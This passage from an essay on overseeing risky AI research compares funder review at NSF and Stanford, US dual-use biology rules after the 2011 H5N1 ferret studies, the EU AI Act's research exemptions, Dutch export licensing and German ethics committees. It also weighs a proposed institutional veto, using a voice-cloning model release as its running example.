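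Many funders ask only about benefits. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) judges proposals partly on their “broader impacts”. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) points out that such criteria are worded in terms of public benefit and societal needs, so applicants have little reason to mention harm. Those who do mention it compete with others who don't. Stanford avoids some of this problem by reviewing ethics after merit, when it already wants to fund the project.

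In a 2022 law, which Counsel Stack reproduces, the US Congress gave NSF two years to start requiring applicants to address ethical and societal considerations where they apply. The deadline was 9 August 2024. Later that month, NSF asked the public how to carry out the law. The Stanford group suggested adding possible harms to the section on broader impacts and recruiting one or two extra reviewers to assess them.

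Then the administration's priorities changed. NSF postponed its 2026 guide for applicants because of a presidential order on federal grants (*PAPPG 24-1 Supplement 1*). *NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG* (Cobb, 2026) describes the draft that followed in July, which reorganises the whole guide and aligns it with several such orders. Public comments closed on 24 August, according to *FASEB Urges NSF to Revise Draft Financial Assistance Guidance* (Neely, 2026).

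### The dispute over altered flu viruses

Biologists have argued about publishing dangerous research for longer than AI researchers have. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin made flu viruses that carried a surface protein from H5N1 bird flu and could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. The researchers said their results would help health agencies recognise dangerous strains in nature. Critics feared an accident or a deliberate release.

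The US National Institutes of Health had helped pay for both projects. In December 2011 a government advisory board, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details that others would need to repeat the experiments. Flu researchers agreed in January 2012 to stop such work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. Officials hoped to send the missing details to scientists with a good reason to see them, but found no practical way to do so. In March the board reviewed revised versions of the papers and reversed its advice, unanimously on Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. The journals published both in full within three months.

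The board became involved only after researchers had made the viruses and written the papers, so the US government introduced rules in March 2012 to find such projects earlier. The rules covered dual-use research of concern, which the government defined as life-science research that could readily be misapplied to cause serious harm. They applied to a project if it used one of 15 listed pathogens and toxins and could have one of seven listed effects, such as making a pathogen easier to transmit or a vaccine less effective. From 2015, universities with federal funding for life-science research also had to have a committee review such projects and to agree on a plan for reducing the risk, or they could lose funding.

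US policy has changed several times since. The government paused funding for some experiments on flu, SARS and MERS in 2014 and replaced the pause with a special review in 2017. It wrote a broader policy in 2024. On 5 May 2025, the day before that policy was due to take effect, President Donald Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days. The order also paused federal funding for “dangerous gain-of-function research”, meaning work that could make a pathogen more harmful in ways that threaten the public.

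The rules are still changing in late 2026. NSF's draft guide would replace its framework for dual-use research of concern with requirements based on the new category, according to R&D World's *NSF mandates immediate open access while disallowing grant funds*. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes US oversight of high-risk biology as a patchwork of laws and agencies, which AI is now putting to the test. AI researchers can therefore learn from biology's long experience of regulation, but it doesn't give them a settled model to copy.

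### What would work for AI?

Funders' power carries over well to AI research. The Dutch team worked outside the United States but depended partly on American money, so a grant condition could have bound it even though an American law could not. A condition also applies to careless applicants, who would not volunteer for a review.

A short list is also useful because most research falls outside it. For AI, the list would have to name capabilities instead of pathogens. It might include cloning a voice from less than a minute of speech, recognising strangers in a crowd or designing toxic molecules. The voice-cloning group would know at once that it needed a review, and a group that counts cattle could go ahead without one.

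However, lists go out of date. The 2012 list of pathogens included no coronavirus. An AI list would need updating far more often. A general language model might also match several entries even if most of its users did nothing dangerous.

Other parts of the oversight system in biology depend on the work needing a laboratory. Someone who read the flu papers still needed a virus, specialised equipment and years of practice to use them, and suppliers or inspectors might have noticed the attempt, whereas anyone with a laptop can download and run a voice-cloning model. A laboratory can also destroy its stocks of a virus, but a university that deletes a model can't remove the copies other people have made. Reviewers in biology may therefore get another chance to intervene, while reviewers of AI research have to decide before release.

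Grant conditions also don't cover research that companies fund themselves, which includes most work on the strongest AI models. Biology has a smaller version of this gap, and Trump's 2025 order called for a plan to govern research without federal funding. Bettelheim and Owens report that AI companies consult federal officials about risks voluntarily. They also cite a warning from university researchers that developers often release new biological AI models without basic safety assessments, and that this would be unacceptable in other parts of the life sciences.

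### What the law requires and exempts

The EU's AI Act of 2024 binds companies but mostly doesn't cover research. It exempts AI systems and models developed and used only for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development before a product goes on the market or into use, except for tests in real-world conditions. These exemptions are sensible because the Act is mainly a product-safety law.

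In the voice-cloning case, the group could build and test its program in the laboratory without any duties under the Act. The company that runs the website would have to mark the audio as artificial in a form that computers can detect, which might help a bank or a phone company if the mark survived the phone call. The group's free release of the model is a borderline case. The Act covers supply “in the course of a commercial activity”, even when nobody pays, but a university can argue that publishing research is not commercial. The Act therefore does the least to regulate the release of the model, which is a decision only the researchers can make.

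Governments can apply export law to research before it is published. In 2012 the Dutch government insisted that Fouchier needed a licence under the EU's dual-use rules to send the flu paper to *Science* in the United States. He applied under protest and received it, and the medical centre then went to court. In 2013 a Dutch court agreed with the government that the exceptions for basic research and public information did not apply, partly because the research had a practical aim. An appeal court set that judgment aside in 2015, but only because the licence had already been granted, leaving nothing to dispute.

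A strict reading of "basic" would exclude much AI research and almost everything done for social good, because that work has a practical purpose. But H5N1 was on the EU's control list and voice cloning as such is not, so the voice-cloning group would probably need no licence. Export rules also mainly cover transfers out of the EU, so they would not stop a swindler in the group's own city.

Germany relies more on advice. After the flu dispute, the German Ethics Council recommended a law and a national commission for risky biological research. The German Research Foundation, the country's largest research funder, and the Leopoldina, its national academy of sciences, preferred to let scientists govern themselves. In 2014 they published joint recommendations for all fields and later set up a committee to promote them. Many universities and institutes now have committees on the ethics of security-relevant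 research.

These committees consider work that others could directly misuse to harm important interests, including life, freedom and property. That description covers voice fraud better than the US list of pathogens or the EU list of exports does. A committee might advise the group to give its model only to clinics. But the committees mostly advise researchers who come to them, and the researchers usually remain free to decide. Germany's constitution protects the freedom of science, which makes a general duty to get permission hard to justify. The scheme covers far more subjects than the American rules but is much less binding.

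### Dialogue or a veto?

The German committees fit a broader European idea called responsible research and innovation. Ulnicane, who studies the politics of technology, explains that this approach treats responsibility as part of how society governs research, rather than as a duty of individual scientists. Research policy, funding and rewards should make responsible choices easier from the start. The approach also favours continuing discussion with social scientists, companies and the public over fixed checklists, because nobody can list all the dangers of a new technology in advance.

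This helps doctoral students with deadlines, who can't be expected to organise such a discussion alone. But even after a good discussion, each participant may leave the decision to someone else.

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, March 2026) proposes giving institutions a veto instead. A committee could stop the transfer or use of research if it found a credible risk of military use, surveillance of marginalised groups or breaches of international law. People from the affected communities would sit on the committee with the same power as the experts. Researchers could appeal, and the rules would protect people from retaliation for objecting to a project.

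They argue that this needs no new treaty. A university could put conditions in its licences. A licence for face recognition, for example, might forbid mass surveillance of political opponents and require the company to report yearly and let the university inspect its premises. A funder could refuse grants to universities that have no such committee.

Sahoo and colleagues support the proposal with a small mathematical model. If *n* organisations share responsibility, and α is the chance that each additional one coordinates with the rest, the share of responsibility that anyone can enforce is

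ρ = αⁿ⁻¹ / n

With their values, α = 0.95 and n = 6, this gives 0.95⁵ / 6, or about 13%. With a veto, they set ρ to 1, which assumes that the veto works perfectly. The veto looks much better in the model because of that assumption, so the result is an illustration, not evidence.

In comparing AI with other fields, they credit inspections and controls on nuclear technology with helping to keep the number of nuclear-armed states to nine, when some had predicted 20 or 30. But inspectors can track uranium, whereas a university can inspect a company that signed a licence but not a stranger who downloads the model, because it has no contract with that person.

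The proposal is also unclear about publication. Sahoo and colleagues say that the veto should not cover inquiry or publication, yet their sample grant condition requires a committee to review research on autonomous systems before it is published. This difference matters a great deal for AI, because publishing a model's weights often transfers the technology itself. Their triggers also leave out fraud by private criminals, so the committee might have no grounds to stop the voice-cloning release.

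### Objections

Many scientists would see any of these schemes as a threat to academic freedom. They can point to the flu dispute, in which a 60-day pause lasted a year and stopped research meant to help detect a pandemic. The objection is strongest against bans on studying a subject and weaker against a condition on releasing a finished model, because researchers can still do the work and publish what they learned.

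Political control is a more serious worry in 2026. A government that can make grants depend on a plan against misuse can also make them depend on other things. AFT's *NSF Federal Register Summary* describes 420 pages of proposed federal grant rules as an "ideological litmus test" that would put research on race, gender and climate change at risk. The AFT is a teachers' union and a party to the dispute, and the rules are not final. Congress has paused them until 11 December, although the union says NSF is going ahead with similar changes. Whoever is right, the dispute shows how much power a funder has. A misuse review is harder to use for political control if the grounds for refusal are few and public, and if the people who assess the risks do not answer to the officials who choose the topics.

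Some schemes take more work than others. Stanford's applicants wrote about a page, and none of those interviewed wanted the statement shorter. One team spent two hours thinking of harmful uses for its technology. The panel took more work, with professors from nine departments. A small college could not assemble one, but it could share a panel with other colleges, much as German researchers can turn to a national committee for advice. Inspecting companies that license research would take far more work, and a university might also lose income from licences.

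Strict rules could also drive research to companies or to other countries. Sahoo and colleagues take this risk seriously because a university that refuses military money may lose it to one that accepts it. They therefore want funders to impose the same conditions on everyone, but admit that national conditions work less well without international agreement. Their evidence for the effect again comes from a model rather than a count of projects that moved. A one-page statement seems unlikely to make researchers move abroad, but a veto over commercial licences might well persuade a researcher to start a company first and publish later, if at all.
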